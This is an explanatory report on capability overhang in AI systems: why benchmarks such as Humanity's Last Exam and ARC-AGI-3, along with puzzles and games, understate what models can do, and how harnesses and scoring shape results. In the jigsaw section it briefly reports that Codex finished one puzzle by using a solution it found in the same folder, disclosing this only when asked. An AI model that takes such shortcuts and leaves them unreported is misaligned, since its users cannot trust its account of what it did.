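# Capability overhang in general-purpose AI: why systems that outperform experts on known material strain the tests designed for them

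## What is a capability overhang, and what does a test of AI measure?

A capability overhang is ability that an AI system already has but that its tests and users have not yet brought out. The term applies mainly to general-purpose systems, chiefly large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write code and operate other software using what they learned from an enormous body of human writing. Developers and outside evaluators compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People write the tasks and usually choose ones that other people find hard.

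In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released an exam that they intended as the last of its kind. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, and OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models, answered 8.0% of them correctly. By June 2026, according to a table in R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% unaided and 64.5% with software tools. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now lists the exam among the "legacy evaluations" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The rise in scores shows how fast models improved on these questions, but it doesn't measure how much harder a question they could answer.

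### The meanings of "overhang"

In older usage, the overhang was surplus computing power. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a world with enough computers to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. Once the software arrived, the owners of those computers could switch to running it, and one powerful system would become many almost at once. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* says researchers use several different definitions of the term, and it recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time. The best definition it offers is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

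Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the word to the software itself in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, as GPT-3 had before it (quoted in Willison, 2023). He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of the model's abilities, which was "something that we'll get to collectively discover in the coming years". He added that nobody knew the full extent of plausible misuses either.

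Clark co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which explains how a company can know so little about its own product. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as developers add computing power, data and model size in the right proportions. A company can therefore roughly predict a larger model's loss before training it. Individual skills, however, can improve abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version managed 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, while the full 280-billion version scored 60%.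 The paper compares predicting one skill, which is a small part of what a model does, to forecasting one day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a seasonal average.

Another observation in the same paper comes closer to what Clark meant, because it concerns skills that, unlike addition, nobody had thought to test. A language model accepts any input, so whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until an input happens to require them. The makers of AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic they liked. Such discoveries have continued with much stronger systems. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book. The model built an animated scene in Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program that Mollick had not known it could operate.

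OpenAI gave the phrase a commercial meaning in January 2026, when *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published the same month, tries to measure this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while it works towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many. Fortune (2026) relayed a post by Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, who said the concept kept coming up at Davos.

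Critics noted that this reading suits a company that sells AI. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* pointed out that heavier use would benefit OpenAI first of all, and that token counts do not establish productivity, let alone what causes it. OpenAI laments in its report that 19% of ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried data analysis, but heise online observed that some of them may have no data to analyse. To the technology analyst Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, talk of a gap between what the models can do and what people do with them looks like a way to avoid admitting that the product has not clearly found its market.

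This criticism of the measurement seems right, and OpenAI partly concedes it. In a footnote to the report, OpenAI calls the comparison of users an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the tools can do. Token consumption measures how much customers use a model, so a model could have a lot of untried ability even if every customer used it heavily, or none even if most customers ignored it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, treats the gap as a business problem for the leading AI companies, which would benefit from having time to reduce it.

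From here on, "capability overhang" means ability that a system already has beyond what its tests or users have brought out. This report is mainly concerned with the tests. The definition is close to Clark's and leaves open whether people should use AI more.

### What a language model learns from

A language model starts as a huge set of parameters with random values. Developers cut text into short pieces called tokens and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable, and repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in any grammar or chemistry. But when the text is a worked algebra solution and the next token is the final answer, a model that hasn't memorised the page can predict the answer reliably only if its parameters carry out something equivalent to the algebra. Afterwards,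 developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings and, in recent systems, on many problems whose solutions a program can check.

Known material is whatever the training text, code and images record. This includes facts and also methods, such as how to integrate by parts or how to eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice question. It also includes the conventions of puzzles, such as which words in a cryptic crossword clue signal an anagram, which crossword writers have often explained in print. Mollick's examples of what current models have absorbed include Bayesian reasoning, the Toyota Production System and Rogerian therapy. He adds that such patterns tend not to appear in the models' output unless the user knows to ask for them, which is one ordinary way for an overhang to arise.

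A question can be new even when everything needed to answer it is already known. Phan and colleagues required original questions, or non-trivial syntheses of published information, that nobody could answer with a quick search. That rule makes it harder for a model to look up the answer, but it cannot keep the relevant methods out of the training text, because the people who wrote the questions learned those methods from the same literature.

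### The parts of a test

A benchmark consists of items, which are individual questions or tasks, and an answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, 24% of the items are multiple-choice. The rest require an exact short answer, which a second language model compares with the key so that a fraction and its decimal equivalent both count.

The score is usually the share of items that a system gets right, but evaluators still have to make choices, such as how to count refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined some test questions under its safety rules. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the refused questions in its place, but dropped significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures.

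Every test has a floor, the score a system would get with no relevant ability, which is 25% on four-option questions. The ceiling is the highest score the test allows in practice, and it is below 100% if some items are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes. A human baseline, the measured score of people on the same test, helps readers interpret the scores in between, but only if they know who took the test, because specialists and non-specialists can score very differently on the same items.

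Evaluators often keep some test items private so that developers cannot train a system on them. Phan and colleagues keep a private set alongside their public questions to detect models that are overfitted to the public ones. Private questions lose their value once they leak, so their owners can be strict about protecting them. According to The Batch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have exposed its private items.

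Another part of a test is the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and may use. An online summary of Anthropic's own testing, also titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*, shows how much "with tools" can cover. Claude Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch pages and run code, and the harness condensed its working context at intervals so that it could continue for up to three million tokens. A blocklist kept it away from known sources that discuss the exam. Another model checked the transcripts for signs that it had found the answers in such sources anyway, and any confirmed case counted as wrong. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% under these conditions, compared with 56.8% on reasoning alone.

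The model was the same in both runs, so the difference of nearly eight points comes from the set-up. Thompson sees a similar effect in everyday use, where he thinks changes to Anthropic's coding harness did more than the model itself to make Claude Opus 4.5 compelling. A score therefore describes a model together with its harness. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a system to perform as well as it can, and they can rarely be sure they have finished it.

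### Why 0% and 100% show so little

A test can distinguish between two candidates only if it includes questions that one can answer and the other cannot. A capable twelve-year-old and a professor of mathematics will both score 100% on a page of long division, despite the large difference in their ability. The same happens when a test is too hard, since the twelve-year-old and a first-year undergraduate will both score zero on a page of unsolved research problems.

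Scores near the bottom are hard to read for other reasons too. The multiple-choice items on Humanity's Last Exam offer five or more options, so blind guessing on them could earn up to about 5% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%. The organisers had removed questions that leading models could already answer, which tilted the set towards those models' mistakes, so the score does not show that GPT-4o knew less than a random guesser. Phan and colleagues warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress. A score near zero is also a poor guide to how the next model will do. GPT-3's accuracy on addition rose from under 1% to 80% with about thirty times as many parameters. Finally, a model may score zero because of the test set-up, when it would have succeeded with a calculator or a better-worded instruction, so a failure shows only that this model, in this set-up, did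 not do the task.

A correct answer is stronger evidence than a wrong one, because it shows that the model has the ability in question, unless the model saw the answer in training or got it by luck. A perfect score therefore sets a lower limit on what a system can do, but no upper limit. Even the lower limit is less firm than it looks, because a system that can do a task may not do it every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

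An exam with an answer key can include only questions that somebody can already answer. Phan and colleagues gave every item in their exam a known solution, and they wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest a capacity for autonomous research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that, before release, the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means they rewrote it so that a computer can check every step. It also reports that they solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which no exam of this type could have included because nobody knew the answers.

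## How does a system trained on known material solve puzzles made for people?

The setter of a puzzle knows the answer, as an examiner does, and also plans how a stranger will find it. For a person, the difficulty of finding it has four parts: recalling facts from many fields, recognising a conventional device, searching through candidates, and having the patience to keep going. A model trained on known material gets most of this cheaply. Take a small puzzle whose solution is one word:

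> Capital of Peru (4); ringed planet (3); metal with symbol Au (3); largest hot desert (2); author of *Emma* (3).

The answers to the clues are LIMA, SATURN, GOLD, SAHARA and AUSTEN. A number in brackets after a crossword clue normally gives the length of the answer, and LIMA does have four letters. But SATURN has six letters and the number beside its clue is 3, so the numbers cannot all be lengths. Puzzle setters also use numbers to show which letter to take from an answer. The fourth letter of LIMA is A, the third letter of SATURN is T, and the other three clues give L, A and S, which completes ATLAS.

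The puzzle doesn't state this rule, but getting a word confirms it. There are 26⁵, or 11,881,376, possible five-letter strings, and a large word-game dictionary contains roughly 12,000 to 13,000 five-letter words, so about one random string in a thousand is a word. Accidental words will be several times more common when the letters come from English answers, because A and E turn up far more often than Q and Z, but a wrong reading will still rarely produce one. For example, the initials of the five answers give LSGSA, and counting from the end of each answer gives LUORT. The same check catches wrong answers. Uranus also has rings, but URANUS would turn the solution into AALAS.

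### Facts and conventions

Language models recall facts easily because their training text often repeats them, as with the many sentences that pair Lima with Peru. The same text covers chemistry, deserts and English novels, whereas a person has to have read about each. *PuzzlePlex*, a set of reasoning puzzles from 2025, leaves out knowledge-heavy games such as Guess My City because modern models already outperform people at them.

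The model still has to combine the facts, and it does much of this in writing. Once it has written LIMA, that word is part of the text it uses to predict what comes next, so it can answer the clues one at a time and come back to them later. Working with letters is slightly harder, because a model may receive SATURN as one or two tokens instead of six letters and has to have learned the spelling as a separate fact. Writing the word out letter by letter usually solves this problem.

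Solvers recognise a puzzle's devices mostly because they have met them before. In the cryptic clue "Wolfed peanut brittle, finally gluten-free! (3,2)", the definition is "wolfed". "Brittle" signals an anagram of PEANUT, and "finally gluten-free" removes the N, the last letter of "gluten". The remaining letters rearrange to ATE UP.

Hawking (2026), in *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find to a Bunch*, put this clue and four harder ones to three consumer chatbots in July 2026. ChatGPT scored 27 out of 50, a service called Oreate 21 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 7, while Hawking gave himself 40. Only Oreate worked out that "a dyer" could stand for A TINTER, an association that no list of crossword conventions would contain. But the test was tiny, and Hawking calls his marks arbitrary. The chatbots were also given isolated clues, without the crossing letters that a person filling in the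 grid would have had. Claude earned all 7 of its points on the first two clues and then, by his account, asked for money, which suggests that a usage limit kept it from earning some of the remaining points.

A specialised program working on full grids does far better. According to PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026), Siddhartha Chatterjee's program Darmok outperformed every human competitor at the 2026 Times championship for cryptic crosswords. A year earlier, it had given up on a semifinal puzzle with one clue unsolved. The clue that decided the 2026 final was "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)", where crossing answers supplied the pattern S_A_F. Both SCARF and SNARF fit the pattern, and both can mean to devour. The wordplay gives SNARF, because a trap is a SNARE and removing the bottom stroke of the E leaves an F. Mark Goodliffe, who had won the title fourteen times, and two other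 finalists got this clue wrong. Darmok got it right, but it is not a general-purpose model, so its win is little evidence of how a chatbot would do with the same grid.

Familiar forms can also mislead a model. Arithmetic problems in schoolbooks seldom include a number the pupil should ignore. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes one that does, in which Oliver picks kiwis over several days and five of Sunday's are a little smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total. A model that has learned to use every number it sees will subtract those five. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on variations like this one than on the original problems.

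### Search and patience

A person who suspects an anagram of P, E, A, U and T has to shuffle the letters, and needs insight or luck to find the word. A model can use computing time instead. With software tools, it can write a short program that checks all 120 arrangements against a word list. Without tools, it can generate a long chain of reasoning in which it proposes candidates, tests them and discards the failures.

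*Seeing Is Not Planning*, a November 2026 benchmark of railway puzzles, gives an idea of how far plain search can go. The solver adds rails and signals to a board within a fixed budget, and the researchers looked for the smallest budget that would work. It reports that a search program settled 970 of 1,000 puzzles by exhausting the possibilities. Another 17 solutions matched a lower limit on the number of rails any solution needs. Exhaustive search has limits, since the researchers could prove the minimum for only 136 of a harder set of 200. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just solved a crossword with no clues* reports a case that depends even more on search, since a crossword without clues gives a solver little beyond word lengths and crossings.

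Competition mathematics requires a search through possible arguments. The problems are new each year, but training books teach the methods that solve them, and a solver can check each logical step. In 2025, Huang and Yang took advantage of this by having models verify and refine their own solutions, and reached a gold-medal score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) credit that pipeline with a drastic improvement over the models' first attempts. Banks (2026) reports in *The illusion of thinking* that by spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on that year's USA Math Olympiad.

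Models can also work through long puzzles without getting bored, though a long solution gives them many chances to make a mistake. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on 300 puzzles drawn from a collection of 62,231 logic puzzles of 94 varieties. A model may work on a single puzzle over dozens or hundreds of turns while a program checks its individual steps.

The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, shows how quickly errors accumulate. Ten discs require 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the sequence only about 36% of the time. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the reasoning models of that period struggled to execute exact steps on such puzzles even when the researchers gave them the algorithm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier on a larger version of a puzzle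 than on a smaller one. A program of a few lines would print all 1,023 moves without error, so how well a model appears to handle long puzzles depends a good deal on whether its harness lets it run code.

### What happens when the rule is new

Suppose the setter keeps the five clues but changes the numbers to 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3. These don't match the lengths of the answers, and as letter positions they give MAOSS. The setter has invented a rule that counting starts at the first vowel of each answer. In LIMA, I is now letter 1, so letter 3 is A. The same rule gives T from SATURN, L from GOLD, A from SAHARA and S from AUSTEN, so the solution is again ATLAS.

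The puzzle is no longer than before, and its facts are no harder, but without a recognisable device the solver has to search for a rule. The count might start in various places, run in either direction, and include all letters or only consonants. A few such choices multiply into hundreds of possible rules. A model can write a program to try them all, but it will find the right one only if its list includes counting from a vowel, and a person or a system still has to come up with that option.

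Trying many rules also makes an apparent solution weaker evidence that the rule is right. If about one random string in a thousand is a word, a search through a thousand wrong rules should produce about one false solution, and probably several if the letters come from English words. A five-letter word that would be good evidence for the second rule a solver tried is therefore poor evidence for the eight-hundredth rule a program tried, so a setter who invents a rule has to supply more to check it against, such as a longer solution or several worked examples.

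People enjoy games of this kind. Scientific American describes variants of noughts and crosses, including one where the first player to make three in a row loses, and reports that most AI models handle such rules poorly. Problems at the International Linguistics Olympiad are more demanding. They give secondary-school students sentences with translations from a language the students have almost certainly never seen, and ask them to work out the grammar, translate new sentences and explain the rules they found. A wrong rule will usually contradict one of the examples, so the students have evidence that my altered puzzle doesn't provide.

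In 2026 the olympiad gave 255 contestants from 46 countries six hours to solve five problems. The languages included Komnzo, Iquito and Central Alaskan Yup'ik. Sánchez and colleagues obtained the problems while they were still confidential, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Members of the olympiad's jury marked the answers of five AI systems using the rubrics they use for students, without knowing which system had written which answers. Sánchez and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have placed fourth. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached silver level with 60.5. The other three systems, all built on smaller open models, did worse than half of the contestants.

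Stored facts seem to have contributed little to the medal-level results. The strongest models may have known something about some of the languages, but Sánchez and colleagues found that this didn't significantly help them solve the problems. Teams that trained small models on past olympiad problems gained nothing from it either. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can work out a rule it has not met before. Still, the rules came from human languages, and linguists have described kinship terms, colour words and verb endings in many of them. A solver who knows what sort of rule to expect has far fewer possibilities to consider than one facing a rule the setter invented.

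The jury could also see how the models reached their answers. Students tended to build one compact analysis of a whole problem, while models reasoned from one question to the next and sometimes contradicted themselves. The organisers had asked for a separate explanation of each question, which may have encouraged this. Even the strongest models missed broad patterns that students found.

An open competition on the same problems limited each entry to 30 minutes on a single modest graphics processor. Under that limit, asking a model to reason step by step, which 33 teams tried, lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, because the reasoning used up the time and made the final answer hard to find in the text. The winning team scored 19.8 on the automatic scale, largely by handling the model's output better. The organisers' best baseline on the same model scored 9.4.

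### Puzzle hunts

In a puzzle hunt, solvers receive pages of text and pictures with no instructions and have to work out what the task is. *PuzzleWorld* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 667 such puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly event. Most of the models tested solved between 1% and 4% of them. In the April 2026 revision, Gemini 3 Pro did best with 18.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o3 with 14.2%.

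People with no experience of puzzle hunts solved 13.9% of the puzzles they tried, and people with a little experience solved 44.4%. Nine people in each group tried four puzzles each, so each figure is based on 36 attempts. The paper assumes that experts would solve 100%, based on how quickly top teams finish at live events.

On most puzzles, o3 didn't complete even the first step of the reference solution. One puzzle hid its message in musical notes through a mixture of binary, Morse code and flag semaphore. The model spotted the Morse code early and stuck to it even as contradictions accumulated. It knew all three codes but failed to notice that Morse code explained only part of the page. The solver of the ATLAS puzzle avoids this mistake by checking the second clue.

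Li and colleagues also trained a small model with 8 billion parameters. Training on worked solutions raised the average share of a puzzle's steps it completed from 4.8% to 11.0%, though it solved no more puzzles than before. Training on the final answers alone reduced that share to 3.0% and the number of puzzles solved to zero. At least for this model, known material helped when it explained how to reach the answer.

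Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMAEVAL*, assembled 1,184 puzzles from harder hunts, which typically take teams of skilled solvers hours or days. The public version, released in July 2026, has 1,161. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best early systems scored about 7% on the standard puzzles and failed on the hardest. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* now lists Claude Fable 5 at 39.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 36.8%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the three are effectively level.

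That average combines very different scores on the easier and harder hunts. Scale AI classes 20% of the puzzles as hard, including those from the MIT Mystery Hunt, and Epoch AI says frontier models still score near zero on them. If that holds for Fable 5, it must be solving about half of the normal puzzles.

EnigmaEval also includes puzzles from Puzzled Pint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on them is about twice Gemini 3 Pro's score on PuzzleWorld. The two collections differ in content and presentation, so this comparison doesn't measure progress between the two models. But it suggests that the 18% in the PuzzleWorld paper is a poor guide to what current systems would score.

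### Jigsaws and other visual puzzles

Li and colleagues examined 30 of o3's failures by hand and traced 16 of them to a step that needed spatial reasoning or sketching. In one, the model solved every word clue but lost the arrangement of four interlocking loops when it converted the page into text. People did about as well on visual puzzles as on textual ones, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.3% on puzzles with text and 14.7% on those with free-form images.

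Jigsaws make the weakness easy to see. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, the screenwriter John August (2026) describes spending several days in July 2026 trying to get OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude to fit photographed pieces together. Claude correctly explained that two matching edges follow the same cut from opposite sides, so one curve, reversed and flipped, should lie on top of the other, but it then proposed both correct and impossible matches. On a 100-piece Snoopy puzzle, it misjudged where the corners of the pieces were and never completed even the border.

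Codex assembled one 36-piece puzzle from clean digital images. It finished a second, but when asked, it reported that it had found a solution in the same folder. On a third, a coloured bullseye, it described the finished picture accurately but put pieces in the wrong places. August calls the exercise a lark with no scientific method, and the models had better tools for some attempts than for others. His account is useful mainly because it separates explaining a method from applying it to a photograph. The models could explain the published methods for solving jigsaws, but they made errors in reading the shapes.

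More systematic work also finds the gap between models and people that August describes, but suggests it may not be permanent. He cites a 2025 benchmark of 1,100 images on which the best models put the pieces in the right order about 30% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. He also quotes researchers whose models began near chance on the simplest jigsaws, reached near-perfect accuracy after training on them, and could then handle more complex arrangements they had not seen. This fits his guess that nobody had tried to teach these models about jigsaws.

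Newer models have largely closed a well-known visual gap on ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles and simple video games. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 95% or higher on all three versions. Visual perception is still a weak point, and it was involved in 73% of the models' wrong answers to Kelly and colleagues' easy questions. One question, which models from several companies got wrong, showed a neon sign and asked for the colour of the third letter in each word. It requires the same letter-counting as the ATLAS puzzle, but with a picture instead of clues. Kelly and colleagues found that more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text, presumably because further reasoning cannot recover a detail the model misread in the image.

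## Why do games and contests stop being difficult?

Unlike a puzzle on a page, a game responds to the player's moves. The player has to act to find things out, remember the results and plan ahead. Fans have documented games such as Pokémon so thoroughly that anyone can look up the solution, and the difficulty is in carrying it out. In an unfamiliar game with unstated rules, the player has to discover the rules by experiment. Chess has simple, public rules, and its difficulty comes from the opponent.

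### Games with published walkthroughs

In early 2025 Anthropic began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s. Fan websites record every map, item and opponent in the game, so the model had probably seen the full solution many times in training. It still spent about three days lost in one cave. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, that May, but its first complete run took around 800 hours, while a person needs a few dozen. Gemini also had a software harness that read map data directly from the game's memory.

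These models knew where to go, but this was little help because they misread the screen, forgot what they had tried and lost track of their position. Text adventures, in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox", don't require reading a picture, but they pose the other problems. When the Center for AI Safety tested models on 25 such games in 2025, the models got much further with the official hint booklets, even though hints for these games have been online for decades. Evidently, a model that had seen a solution in training could not necessarily recall it step by step.

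Newer models need less help with games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only the screen image. The model also beat the card game Slay the Spire and a randomised daily challenge in the sequel, which came out after its training data ended. The sequel is a better test of adaptation than Pokémon, though a player who knows the first game starts with a large advantage.

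Once a system can finish a fixed game, further improvement can show up only as fewer hours or moves, and the shortest possible route limits how far those can fall. When people publish recordings of successful runs, they also add to the known material for the next model.

### ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the 2019 version, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning, so an average task takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched the third version, which replaced the grid puzzles with games.

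The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Pressing a key might move a square, and moving the square onto another shape might change its colour, but the player receives no explanation of what this achieves. The official instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", then explain only how to reply. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

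The designers tried to keep known material out. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and green does not mean "go". To check that two games were distinct, the foundation looked for one program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If such a program existed, the games were probably too similar. Automated players also pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and no level after the tutorial was supposed to be winnable by luck.

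Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. Over the project, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with a median attempt of 7.4 minutes. The finished benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for competitions. The public games are deliberately easier, and the private ones use mostly different mechanics.

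This selection explains why the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. People have solved every game, but a typical person would not solve all of them. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

To score each level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the number of actions the model took, then squares the result. The baseline is the action count of a slightly better than median player among those who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes one fifteenth of the total score and the last contributes a third.

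At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The scoring formula makes the models' play look even worse than it was. A model that completed only the tutorial level of every five-level game, using four times the baseline number of actions, would score about 0.4%. If it matched the baseline player's efficiency on those tutorials, it would still score only 6.7%. The launch scores are consistent with models making some progress on the tutorials and almost none beyond them.

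Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and the foundation's staff reviewed 160 recorded games to find out why. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the result as a diagnosis of how the models reason. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, and the foundation's analysis prompted OpenAI's engineers to investigate what was still limiting the model.

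### How two settings tripled a score

A reasoning model writes private notes before it answers. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded these notes after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief comments, but not the plans or deductions behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early observations.

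OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private notes from turn to turn, and compaction has the model summarise a long history and continue from the summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as much text because it no longer had to rediscover the rules before each move.

The low score had therefore understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could already do, an unusually clear example of a capability overhang. This also complicates the earlier diagnosis, because a player who forgets its reasoning after each move will seem unable to learn from experience, whatever its ability. OpenAI did not rerun GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so the experiment does not show how much of their failure had the same cause.

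The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just achieved. The comparison favors OpenAI because Sol's 38.3% comes from the easier public games, while the foundation's official scores come from the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised Sol's official 7.8% by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22%. Opus 5 may also have had an advantage. The Decoder described the main point of dispute as whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

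### Which score counts?

The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, so it had good reason to give official runs a plain harness, with no tools or special help. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Much of the 97.1% evidently came from a strategy that people had worked out, which suited some games and not others. The foundation left custom harnesses to a separate community leaderboard, whose scores it does not normally verify.

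Some custom systems have achieved very high scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. But the foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high public score can mean very little.

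Retained reasoning and compaction differ from a hand-built strategy because they contain no information about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder quotes. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

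By September the foundation was publishing two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. It reports 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning in a form outsiders cannot read and compacts long histories. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000, because a model that understands a game makes fewer moves and each move costs money.

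Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, so part of the gap between them is not due to memory. The table compares scores from matching settings. Its last two rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol row comes from OpenAI's own test on the public games.

| Model | Reasoning not retained | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
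| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Model rankings can also change with the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the perfect score with the adapter.

Someone choosing between models under equal conditions might reasonably prefer the Standard score. The higher score is the relevant one for judging what a system can do, because the model won those games without hints about them. OpenAI's model also retains its own reasoning in ordinary use, and the same test would be unfair to a person whose memory was wiped after each move.

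Even a score of 100% gives only a lower limit on a model's efficiency, because the formula gives no extra credit beyond 1.15 times the human baseline. A model that needed 87% of the baseline actions would get the same score for a level as one that needed 10%.

### The December competition results

The foundation also runs annual competitions in which entries work offline on limited hardware. In 2025 the best team scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, and ARC Prize put the cost at $0.20 per task. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) called the emergence of the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and tries to improve it, the defining theme of that year. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% for 2026.

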